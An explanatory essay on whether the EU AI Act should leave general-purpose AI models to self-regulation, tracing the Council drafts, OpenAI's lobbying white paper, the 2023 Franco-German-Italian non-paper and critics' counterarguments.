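# Whether general-purpose AI models can be left to self-regulation: the EU's reasoning, its critics and what regulators have done

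## How the EU sorts AI by risk, and why general-purpose models did not fit

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, approved it in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force that August. Much like older EU laws on toys or medical devices, it requires companies to meet safety requirements before selling a product, and the requirements get stricter as the likely harm gets worse.

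General-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, did not fit that design well. A hiring tool is built for one purpose, so a regulator can assess what happens when it works badly. A language model can write a wedding speech, fix a computer program or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for. Between 2021 and 2023, EU governments considered exempting such models from the Act's binding duties, arguing that risk comes from how people use a model. Critics replied that the models themselves carry risks, and that someone other than the developer needs to check the most capable ones.

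### The model and the product

The law distinguishes AI models from AI systems, although people use "ChatGPT" to mean both the website and the technology behind it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable distinction for today's neural networks. A model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture (the structure in which the network combines them). A system is the model plus everything around it, including an interface that takes requests and returns answers. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5.

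The legal definitions in *Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces online, are roughly similar. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. A general-purpose AI system is a product, like a chatbot, that runs on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. Software that uses the same model only to sort CVs is also an AI system, but not a general-purpose one.

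The Act also defines the roles of the companies involved. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A downstream provider builds a product on a model, usually another company's, though the legal definition also covers a company that uses its own model. A deployer uses the finished system in its work. For example, a large developer may supply a language model to a small software firm, which turns it into a CV sorter that a supermarket chain uses to hire cashiers. Most of the argument about general-purpose models is over which of these companies should bear the duties.

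Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss suggest that regulators could miss problems if they look only at products or only at models. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but this remedy applied to the service, and the personal data may have stayed embedded in the model. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court did not blame the underlying model, because components that the developers had added drew out the offending output.

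Lawmakers had given much more thought to systems than to models. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in the academic and regulatory documents they reviewed, against 43 for "AI model". *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory note in the final Act, calls for a clear definition of general-purpose models that sets them apart from systems. Yet the Act defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model".

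### Four levels of risk

None of this was in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which dealt with systems and their uses. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, promised in the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) that the rules would "intervene where strictly needed", when people's safety and fundamental rights were at stake. To find those places the proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels:

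- Prohibited uses, such as social scoring, which means ranking people by their behaviour or personal traits. Legislators have since lengthened the list. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now counts nine banned practices, the newest of them the generation of sexual images of people without their consent.
- High-risk uses, which are lawful if the provider meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Examples include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI safety parts in surgical robots.
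- Transparency-only uses, which the Commission called "limited risk". Its main example was the chatbot, whose users should know that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters and video games. The Commission's announcement, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, put the vast majority of AI systems here and left them alone, apart from offering voluntary codes of conduct.

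A system's risk level depends on its "intended purpose". The Commission's copy of the definitions defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's own description therefore largely determines the risk level. For example, software that ranks short texts by relevance is minimal-risk if the firm selling it markets it for organising newsletters, but high-risk if the firm markets it for organising job applications, even if the code is the same.

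Other definitions in the Act also depend on the intended purpose. "Performance" is a system's ability to achieve that purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from it in ways one could expect of people. A modification can count as substantial if it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. This is sensible for a product with one job, because its performance, misuse and modification can all be judged against that job.

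### A model with no single purpose

OpenAI released GPT-3, one of the best language models of its day, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. Boine and Rolnick (2023) observe in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that GPT-3 had no intended purpose. It was therefore hard to say which of the four risk levels it belonged to, or what would count as misusing it.

There were two obvious ways to fit a general-purpose model into the Act's risk categories, and neither works well. One is to treat a model without a stated purpose as having no risk level until somebody gives it a purpose. The developer then has no obligations, while the software firm with the CV sorter becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to answer for the accuracy and bias of a model that it did not train and probably cannot inspect. The other is to treat every possible use as intended. The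 model is then high-risk because someone could screen job applicants with it, even if all its customers use it to write recipes. The Council of the EU's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text* (2021), took the first approach. It treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so they triggered none of the Act's requirements.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it fell under the 2021 scheme's rule for chatbots, which required that users be told they were talking to a machine. That rule did not address what the underlying model could do, or the thousands of other products that might run on it.

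Boine and Rolnick trace the mismatch to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which proposed to judge an AI application by its sector and intended use together. They say the scandals of the preceding years had shaped the drafters' picture of AI. American courts had used COMPAS, a statistical score, to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica found it to be biased against Black defendants. Cambridge Analytica had inferred voters' personalities from their Facebook activity to target them with political messages. Both cases involved narrow tools, and the harm came from the data and the setting, so a law based on intended use suits such tools well. Boine and Rolnick call the Commission's decision to keep that approach in 2021 an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices constrain later ones.

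The dates partly support them, since GPT-3 was public and well known before the proposal came out. But the dates don't show whether the Commission overlooked such models or believed that rules on the finished products would be enough, a view that many people later defended openly.

Legislators eventually added a separate basis for regulating the most advanced models, "systemic risk", which depends on a model's capabilities and reach instead of its purpose. Products are still regulated by intended purpose. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that this concept is typical of product safety law but "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems, and that some providers were already trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. If the provider's documents define the purpose, such an exclusion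 could save the provider a good deal of money.

### Who writes the rules, and who checks

Once lawmakers decide that a law should cover a model, they must still decide who checks that the developer has complied. There are at least two options between self-regulation and government inspection, though people in this debate often speak as if those were the only choices. Other industries use all four.

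| Step | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies | The companies, with no legal penalty for failing | The American film industry gives its own films age ratings |
| Co-regulation | The law sets the duty; a code drawn up with industry describes how to meet it | The company first, with a regulator behind it | EU law requires hygienic food handling, and trade bodies write guides on how to achieve it |
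| Internal control | The law, usually with technical standards | The provider itself, with no outside body involved | A toaster manufacturer checks its own product against EU safety rules and applies the CE mark |
| External review | The law, a regulator or an agreement with the developer | People the developer does not control | An approved outside body assesses a pacemaker before the manufacturer may sell it |

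The steps can overlap. For example, a company may follow a co-regulatory code but be the only one checking its compliance. External review can also come after a product's release, as it does for the largest online platforms, which EU law requires to undergo independent audits while they are running.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure for demonstrating that they meet the Act's requirements. For most of these systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, by internal control, with no external review. Where the Act does require external review, the reviewer is a "notified body", an organisation that national authorities have approved to test and certify.

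The July 2026 amendment to the Act, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shows how rarely that happens. Among high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive areas, which includes hiring, education and credit, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. The provider of a CV sorter does its own assessment. AI systems that serve as safety parts in regulated products come under the high-risk rules only if the product's own law requires outside assessment. Even then, some product laws let a manufacturer choose a procedure that relies on agreed European technical standards instead, and the amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this choice when the product contains high-risk AI.

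Requiring outsiders to examine general-purpose models before release would therefore be stricter than what the Act requires for software that decides who gets a job interview. There may be good reasons for such a requirement, but applying the rules for high-risk systems to these models would not create it.

### What "low-risk" stands for

"Low-risk" is shorthand for proposals to keep general-purpose AI models free of binding duties, but no EU text ever classed the models that way. The Council proposed an exemption in 2021, and France, Germany and Italy favoured codes of conduct in an informal paper in November 2023.

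A spam filter and an exempt language model both escape the mandatory requirements, so it is easy to call both "low-risk", but they escape for different reasons. The Commission put spam filters in the bottom category because it had considered what they do and judged it harmless. Supporters of exempting general-purpose models argued that the law should apply only once someone put a model to a use, because the model itself was the wrong thing to judge. Evidence that a model can do dangerous things would be enough to refute a "low-risk" label. To refute the case for the exemption, critics also have to show that rules on the uses would fail to prevent the danger.

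### Timeline

- 21 April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 29 November 2021: The Council's Slovenian presidency circulates a draft that exempts general-purpose AI systems.
- 6 December 2022: The Council adopts its negotiating position, a week after the release of ChatGPT.
- June 2023: The Parliament adopts its position, with duties for foundation models, the term then in use for much the same thing as general-purpose models.
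- November–December 2023: France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct for foundation models; on 9 December the Council and Parliament reach a deal on the Act.
- 1 August 2024: The Act enters into force.
- July–August 2025: The code of practice for general-purpose models comes out on 10 July, and the Act's duties for those models begin to apply on 2 August.
- July–August 2026: An amendment of 8 July postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028; the Act's general date of application is 2 August.

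## The case for leaving models to self-regulation

Proposals to keep binding rules off general-purpose models changed considerably between 2021 and 2023. Slovenia wanted to exempt the models completely. France then proposed duties that a developer could opt out of, and OpenAI asked for an easier opt-out. By November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had accepted binding rules for products such as chatbots, but wanted codes of conduct instead for the models inside them. All these proposals rest on the view that the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself.

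### Article 52a: no purpose, no duties

EU governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the chair drafts compromise texts for the others to discuss. Slovenia, then the chair, circulated its draft on 29 November 2021, after 18 governments had sent written comments on the Commission's proposal. The other governments had not agreed to Slovenia's draft.

The Council of the EU's text added a four-paragraph Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not by itself make the system subject to the Act. (The drafts of this period did not clearly separate models from systems.) Anyone who sold or used the system for a purpose the Act did regulate would become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. So would a company that built it into a regulated product, even without modifying it. Open-source systems got no special treatment.

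The presidency gave its reason a week earlier, in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). If another company builds general-purpose technology into its system, the technology's original provider may have little or no influence over whether that system complies with the Act.

This is a reasonable point about many AI products. Whether a CV sorter treats older applicants fairly depends partly on the language model, but also on the software firm's instructions, its cutoff score for rejecting people, and whether anyone reads the rejected applications. The model's developer sees none of this. The developer also can't say in advance how accurate the model needs to be, because an error rate that is fine for recipe suggestions could be lethal for drug doses.

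Several of the presidency's examples of general-purpose systems fit the argument well. Companies often buy speech recognition, translation and pattern detection as components. EU law holds a toymaker, not its plastic supplier, responsible for the safety of the finished toy, and Article 52a treated the supplier of a speech recogniser in much the same way. But the presidency's list also included question answering, so the exemption would have covered GPT-3 as well.

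In practice, the exemption would have left the models to self-regulation. Under an explanatory recital, the developer of an exempt system was expected to cooperate "as appropriate" with companies that did have duties, but Article 52a itself did not require this. The draft also encouraged providers of systems outside the high-risk class to write codes of conduct and apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily. General product safety law would have served as a safety net for AI in ordinary consumer products.

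The weak point was that the draft gave a downstream provider no right to a description of the model it was responsible for.

### Articles 4a to 4c: duties with an exit

France, which held the presidency next, deleted Article 52a in May 2022. It wanted to divide responsibility more fairly between providers of general-purpose systems and providers of the high-risk systems that might use them. The article's replacement, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), was much stricter on paper.

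Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems, explicitly including pre-trained models, were subject only to Article 4b and the Act's bans and transparency rules. Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Its provider had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. France left out the requirements on record-keeping and human oversight, which a developer can hardly meet when someone else runs the product.

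In those requirements, France defined a system's "intended purpose" as its possible high-risk uses. Ranking job applicants is one such use, and almost any capable language model can do it, so Article 4b would have covered almost all of these models.

However, the provider still did the checking, and no outsider would examine the model before release. Under the Act's internal control procedure, a provider checks its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and checks that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation. France required only the last two checks from providers of general-purpose systems. The provider also had to keep its documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

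Most high-risk systems were to get similar treatment. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's earlier draft, the law should limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the other risks of AI. This argument rests on a shortage of competent inspectors, so it would weaken as inspectors gained experience.

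Article 4c entirely exempted a provider from Article 4b if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of statistically significant misuse also had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

How much this exemption helped developers would have depended on how strictly the authorities read "sufficient reasons". A developer that sells access to a language model to thousands of companies and forbids them to use it for hiring can be fairly sure that a few will do so anyway. On a strict reading, that knowledge would disqualify the developer, and no popular model could ever be exempt. If the authorities read the phrase leniently, a sentence in the terms of service would be enough to avoid most of the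 Act.

Small and medium-sized firms would have been exempt from Article 4b without having to exclude any uses of their models. The exemption makes sense as a way to reduce paperwork, but it fits oddly in a law based on risk, since a small laboratory's model can be used to sort CVs just as a large company's can.

The Council changed these articles under the next presidency, held by Czechia. The new drafts left the detailed requirements to implementing acts, which are decisions by which the Commission fills in a law. The Council of the EU (2022) also added a reference confirming that providers of general-purpose systems could apply codes of conduct. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) objected to the use of implementing acts because it thought the question mattered too much to companies to be left to an administrative body. So at least part of the industry disliked uncertainty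 about the rules as well as the prospect of strict ones. A year later, "legal certainty" was one of the three governments' main demands.

### OpenAI's white paper

In June 2022, while Articles 4a to 4c were under discussion, three OpenAI staff met Commission officials in Brussels. They were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. Perrigo's TIME article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), gives details from the Commission's record of the meeting, which the magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. In September, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page document, *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

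OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but that people could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes. The company would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide whether someone was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used it to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person then reviewed. OpenAI argued that only the first use calls for strict rules, even though the model is the same in both.

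OpenAI believed that it already qualified for the exemption in Article 4c, since it barred most high-risk uses. It objected to the clause about foreseeable misuse, and its objection was a good one. If knowing about possible misuse costs a developer its exemption, the developer has a reason not to look. OpenAI proposed to delete the clause and to exempt a provider that did three things:

- exclude high-risk uses in its instructions;
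- periodically assess how people might misuse the system;
- take reasonable measures against the misuse it found.

The change would have removed the incentive to ignore risks. It would also have let the developer judge, at least at first, whether its assessments were good enough and its measures reasonable. OpenAI said it already did all three things, so it would have had to do little more.

OpenAI also wanted labelling rules to cover systems that produce text people could mistake for human writing, instead of the high-risk classification proposed in a draft Parliament report. It asked to be allowed to make safety fixes without a new conformity assessment, although it noted that such assessments might not apply to it at all. And it wanted the high-risk categories for education and employment to cover only systems that materially affect people's opportunities, which would exclude uses such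 as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

OpenAI still supported some regulation. It wrote that realising the benefits of advanced AI required oversight "beyond industry alone", and it backed a fast procedure for adding new high-risk uses to the Act's list. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the document for Perrigo, summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate". That fairly describes the proposed exemption for models, but not the company's attitude to high-risk uses.

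Slovenia had excused developers because they had little influence over downstream use, but OpenAI argued in its white paper that it deserved an exemption because it had so much. Customers reached GPT-3 through an application programming interface, a connection to OpenAI's own servers, which let the company review sign-ups, monitor use and cut off repeat offenders. If this control worked as well as OpenAI thought, a legal duty on the developer would be neither unfair nor impractical. Slovenia's argument applies much better to a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because that developer loses control of the model.

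When TIME published the document in June 2023, OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for it, and that it described how the company deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft Act at the time. OpenAI added that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities, but it did not withdraw the argument. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI had supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category.

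By then Parliament had dropped the amendment on human-sounding text and chosen a shorter list of duties for foundation models over the full high-risk requirements. Perrigo concluded that the lobbying appeared to have succeeded. The documents show what OpenAI asked for and what Parliament later did, but not how much OpenAI influenced the outcome, because Microsoft and Google had made much the same case.

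### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper, an informal discussion document, on 18 November 2023. The Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models in the final law, and negotiators had been moving towards a compromise in which duties would vary with a model's potential impact. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* (2023) described the non-paper as a U-turn that made that compromise less likely. The next negotiating session with the Parliament was on 6 December.

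The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, opens with the hope that European companies will compete in the "global race of AI", but its case does not depend on that. The three governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the application is where the inherent risks lie. They therefore wanted to distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems, and thought regulating the systems fitted the Act's approach better. They conceded much more than Article 52a, which would have exempted both. Under their proposal, ChatGPT could have faced binding rules as a product, while the model behind it came under a code of conduct.

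The governments also opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. This is an argument about what regulators know, and it doesn't depend on where the risk lies. Someone who thought the models were dangerous could still believe nobody yet knew which rules would make them safer. The governments wanted to rely on codes "in the meantime", which suggests a temporary arrangement. The codes could follow the Act's existing provision for voluntary codes and the principles of the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 group of large industrial democracies had agreed a code for AI developers. That code was less than three weeks old, so it had barely been tested either. But a voluntary code is easier to correct than an EU regulation, which is probably the best defence of the governments' preference.

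They also rejected a two-tier approach, with extra rules for the most powerful models, but gave no reason. Nine days later, DOT Europe and five other technology industry associations (2023) objected in *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* that the proposed criteria for "highly capable" or "high impact" models had no clear link to the risk that a finished system might pose. Such tiers will seem arbitrary to anyone who believes that risk comes from use, because a very capable model may be used only to write recipes while a less capable one is used to screen job applicants.

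Instead of meeting legal requirements for safety, each developer would have to produce a model card with the relevant information about how its model worked, what it could do and where its limits lay. The governments' examples were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They said developers already disclosed these things, which was too generous, since OpenAI had refused that March to reveal the size of GPT-4. The best-behaved companies would have had to do little more than they were already doing. "Intended use" was also an odd item to include, because the difficulty with these models was that they had no specific intended use.

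The governments said an "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and could check how developers applied the model cards, but they did not commit to these checks. Other companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. This gave downstream providers a useful role, because they work with the models every day and may notice when a card is wrong.

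There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system might follow, but only after:

1. an observation period of a fixed length, which the governments did not specify, had passed;
2. developers had repeatedly broken the code's transparency requirements;
3. someone had observed and reported the breaches, and the developers had failed to correct them;
4. the authorities had analysed the failures and carried out an impact assessment.

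Even then, sanctions "could" follow but were not required, and they applied only to breaches of transparency. A developer that published a frank and accurate card would have given no grounds for sanctions, however dangerous its model was.

### How self-regulation can be mandatory

The three governments used "mandatory self-regulation" to describe a system in which the law would require developers to define and publish a model card for every foundation model. They called this requirement "the mandatory element of this self-regulation". Developers' own best practice would largely determine what the card contained and how safe a model should be.

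Company law has a similar arrangement. EU rules require listed companies to publish a statement on how they govern themselves and to explain any departure from the governance code they follow. The statement is compulsory even though much of the conduct it describes is not. The rules rely on investors to read it and punish bad practice. Under the non-paper, that role would fall to the companies that build on foundation models and to the public, who could read about suspected violations.

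On the scale from self-regulation to external review, the mandatory card falls between self-regulation and co-regulation. As in co-regulation, there is a legal duty and there might be a supervisor. But the duty covers only disclosure, so a company would not have to act on anything the card revealed. During the observation period, a company that ignored the duty would face only bad publicity.

### The argument in premises

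None of these documents contains the whole argument. Put together, and in its strongest version, it goes roughly like this:

1. The law should give duties to whoever is best placed to see and control a risk.
2. The risk from a general-purpose model depends mainly on its use, and the company that chooses the use is better placed to see and control it than the model's developer.
3. Rules on uses, together with information from the developer, are enough to prevent serious harm.
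4. Nobody yet knows which binding rules on models would work, and premature rules would do more harm than waiting.
5. During the wait, developers will mostly keep to codes of conduct, and others will notice in time if they don't.
6. So the law should regulate uses, and leave models to codes of conduct with a duty to publish information.

The first premise is a judgement about how to divide responsibility, and most critics of the exemption would accept it. The other four are empirical. Slovenia's argument depended on only the first three. The non-paper needs all five, because it proposed a temporary regime and expected that regime to work.

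The argument that risk lies in the application depends on the claim that examining a model reveals little about the danger, and that examining what a particular company does with it reveals much more. It is not enough that an unused model harms nobody, because the same is true of a stick of dynamite, and the law controls who may make and store dynamite. The claim is plausible for bias in hiring. Whether it also holds for help with cyberattacks, for example, depends on what the models can do and who can get hold of them.

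The argument depends most on its third premise. The Act's rules on uses bind companies that build or deploy products in listed areas, so they do little about harm from a person who uses a model directly and does not intend to obey the Act. Those rules may be enough if such harm is rare or minor, but if it can be severe, the argument fails even if its claims about CV sorters are all correct.

The last two empirical premises can also change with time. In late 2023 regulators had very little experience with binding rules for foundation models, so it was reasonable to call the proposed rules untested. That objection weakens the longer such rules operate. Whether developers keep to voluntary codes was largely guesswork in 2023, but several years of conduct can settle the question.

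### Later defences of the use-based view

The view persisted after the negotiations, and its academic defenders often appeal to technological neutrality, the principle that a law should set requirements for an activity without singling out a technology. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the original proposal as neutral and context-specific, and considers the compute thresholds that legislators added for models a significant shift away from that approach. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, calls the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

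*Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* (2025) examined the AI Act's definition of AI, risk categories and enforcement, and concluded that departures from neutrality, including the provisions for general-purpose models, had significantly improved the Act's scope and made it more future-proof. In the AI Act's case, this is evidence against the usual reason for valuing neutrality, which is that neutral laws are expected to age better. The trouble that the neutral 2021 text had with GPT-3 is further evidence.

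The best-known defender of self-regulation among the people who wrote the Act is Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal and left the Commission in July 2024. That summer he told Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (2024), that the proposal had contained no rules on foundation models, and that the Parliament and the Council felt a need to address them after ChatGPT appeared. He did not attack the result at that stage.

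Mazzini was blunter a year later in his talk *EU AI Act* (2025), where one of his points was "Use is what matters (good or bad)". He said the shift from AI applications to AI models had helped make the law too complex. He also called the rules on general-purpose models vague and said they left essential details to a code of practice. He pointed out that much other EU law already applied to AI, including the rules on product liability, online platforms and consumer credit. Earlier that year he had told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* (2025), that if he were advising now he would start sector by sector, with a very limited and clear set of high-risk uses.

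In September 2025 Mazzini went further in an interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. According to the translated quotations in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* (2025), he said ChatGPT had put legislators under "enormous time pressure" amid "apocalyptic scenarios". He now doubted whether the law should regulate AI technology at all and thought it would have been better "to close specific legal gaps". He wanted the EU to stop the Act or change it substantially.

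Mazzini drafted the AI Act and knows what its original design was for, so his account of how the model rules came about deserves weight. He objects that they were made in haste, but legislators in a hurry can still be right that a gap exists. His later doubts also extend beyond the model rules to the Act as a whole. Erixon shares many of these doubts in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* (2025), but argues that the general-purpose provisions are not the whole problem because the Act's basic legal concepts are also faulty.

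Mazzini's alternative also differs from the non-paper's. He would rely on existing law and narrow new rules for particular uses, all binding, and in these talks and interviews he did not argue that developers could be trusted to police their own models. One can therefore agree with his focus on use and still reject self-regulation.

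## The case against exempting the model

Few critics of the exemption denied that risk depends on how people use a model. They mainly argued that rules on uses would not be enough, because some faults arise while a developer is building a model, and rules on hiring software, for example, don't bind that developer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, pointed out this gap in the public consultation of August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, as its head of European policy recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). The objections made over the next two years vary a good deal in strength.

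### What a customer cannot repair

In April 2023 a group of researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere sent EU negotiators a policy brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). More than 50 people and organisations signed it, according to the AI Now Institute. The five considerations were:

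- The definition of general-purpose AI should be broad, and not limited to chatbots and language models.
- The models carry risks of their own and have already caused harm, and companies cannot effectively reduce these risks at the application stage.
- The law should cover the whole product cycle, so that developers answer for their data and design choices.
- A standard legal disclaimer should not release a developer from responsibility.
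- The law should not endorse narrow methods of evaluation, which could turn scrutiny into box-ticking.

The second and third points depend on how companies build AI products. A software firm that wants a CV sorter usually takes a finished model and may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the firm's own examples. The developer has already chosen the original training data, which the firm normally can't inspect. Gebru and colleagues noted that models had memorised phone numbers, addresses and medical documents and could reproduce them. They argued that such harms would occur however the firm adapted the model, so only the developer could address them.

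The case against exempting the model is strong for memorised data, as Italy's dispute with OpenAI suggests. Even Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety nearly always depends on context, make an exception for models that output memorised copyrighted material.

The argument is weaker for bias and factual errors. The firm can test its CV sorter on matched pairs of applicants, filter the output or switch to another model. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, a reply to the November 2023 non-paper, accepts that application developers can reduce factual mistakes, but adds that a more accurate model would make every product built on it more reliable. So downstream developers can often repair a fault, but the repair may cost more and work less well than fixing the model.

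### One flaw, many products

The Future of Life Institute also called foundation models a "single failure point". If a thousand products run on the same model, they can all inherit its mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) gives an example from Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face: when OpenAI adjusts a model, products that other companies have tuned to the earlier version can suddenly stop working properly.

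In hiring, a flaw shared by many employers could do more harm than a different flaw at each one. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another, but if all the employers use the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason. Each employer would see only its own decision, so it would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

The best reply is that a shared component is also easier to fix. The developer of a hosted model can correct a fault for all its customers at once, and will want to if they complain. This is a good answer for faults that customers notice, but it doesn't help with the hiring example or with models people have already downloaded.

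In January 2023, the German law professor Philipp Hacker wrote with Andreas Engel and Theresa List in Verfassungsblog's *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* that regulating a model at its source would be prohibitive and inefficient. That December, he took the opposite view in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act*, also on Verfassungsblog, arguing that it is better to fix an error once at the source than a thousand times in deployment. He appealed to the "least-cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

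The two positions conflict less than they appear to. In January the question was whether developers should meet the full high-risk requirements for every possible use of a model. In December Hacker wanted basic standards for problems that recur across uses, such as poor cybersecurity. Risks that are much the same in every product are more efficient to deal with at the source than downstream, but the reverse is true of risks that change with the use.

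### Duties without access

The Act's high-risk requirements assume that the company selling a product knows how it was made. In October 2022 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* went through the requirements one by one on behalf of a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms. A firm that builds on someone else's model can't check the quality of the training data, because it has no access to them. It can't write full technical documentation or make sure the developer built accuracy and robustness into the model. It also can't guarantee the developer managed risk and quality properly, so it would have to rely on the developer's good faith.

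The Alliance wanted developers of cutting-edge models to make them comply with EU requirements as far as possible before selling them. This would have saved its members money, but the problem it described is real, because nobody should be legally required to vouch for data they cannot see.

Supporters of the use-based approach could answer that the firm needs information from the developer, and that providing it does not require regulating the model's safety. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 AI companies, took roughly this position. It agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, and it opposed stricter rules for a top tier of models. But it wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for developers, because without good documentation downstream companies would face "a liability risk that they cannot adequately manage". It added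 that without such rules, large developers could gain market power by offering to cover their customers' legal liability, which smaller competitors could not afford to do.

Information about a model would solve a large part of the problem. A firm could avoid a model unsuitable for hiring, and a regulator could see what the firm had relied on. But the firm still could not repair the model, and if it had only a handful of suppliers, it might not find a better one.

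### The disclaimer

The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 kept Article 4c, which exempted developers whose instructions ruled out high-risk uses. Gebru and colleagues compared such disclaimers to online privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data. They argued that a sentence deep in the technical documentation would protect the developer and remove its reason to examine the model carefully. The customer would then be liable for choices that only the developer had made.

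Hacker, Engel and List expected the opposite problem. They wrote in a footnote that the exemption would generally fail because of its good-faith condition. They thought developers would then have to list all possible applications of their models and plan for the risks of each, a task that "borders on the impossible".

The two objections assume opposite readings of the good-faith condition, but the clause was badly designed on either reading. It made a developer's duties depend on what the developer had written about its customers, even though the faults that worried Gebru and colleagues would be in the model regardless of the instructions.

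### Why lawyers doubted that intended use could work

In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued that sorting AI by purpose fails for generative AI because the professional user, not the provider, decides the purpose. Ordinary consumers, whom the Act mostly leaves out, also create some of the risk. Duties that begin only with a high-risk use would come too late to influence how the developer builds the model, but treating every model as high-risk would be over-regulation.

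Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore proposed a separate "general-risk" category with duties designed for these models. It would cover issues that the high-risk rules barely addressed, such as developers training models on people's work without permission or payment. Providers of very large models would also have to check regularly for harm to society, as EU law already requires of the biggest online platforms.

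Helberger and Diakopoulos also pointed out that developers had begun to sort uses by risk themselves. OpenAI's terms imposed extra conditions on uses in healthcare, finance and news, some of which the Act did not count as high-risk. The terms for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, banned medical advice. They thought such terms were useful but wanted regulators to check whether they were fair, because the developer usually knows more than the customer and has more bargaining power.

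*The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) took a similar view of the existing categories. It argued that classing language models as high-risk could impede European development, and that under the rule for chatbots, people would learn that a machine had written an answer but not whether the answer was true.

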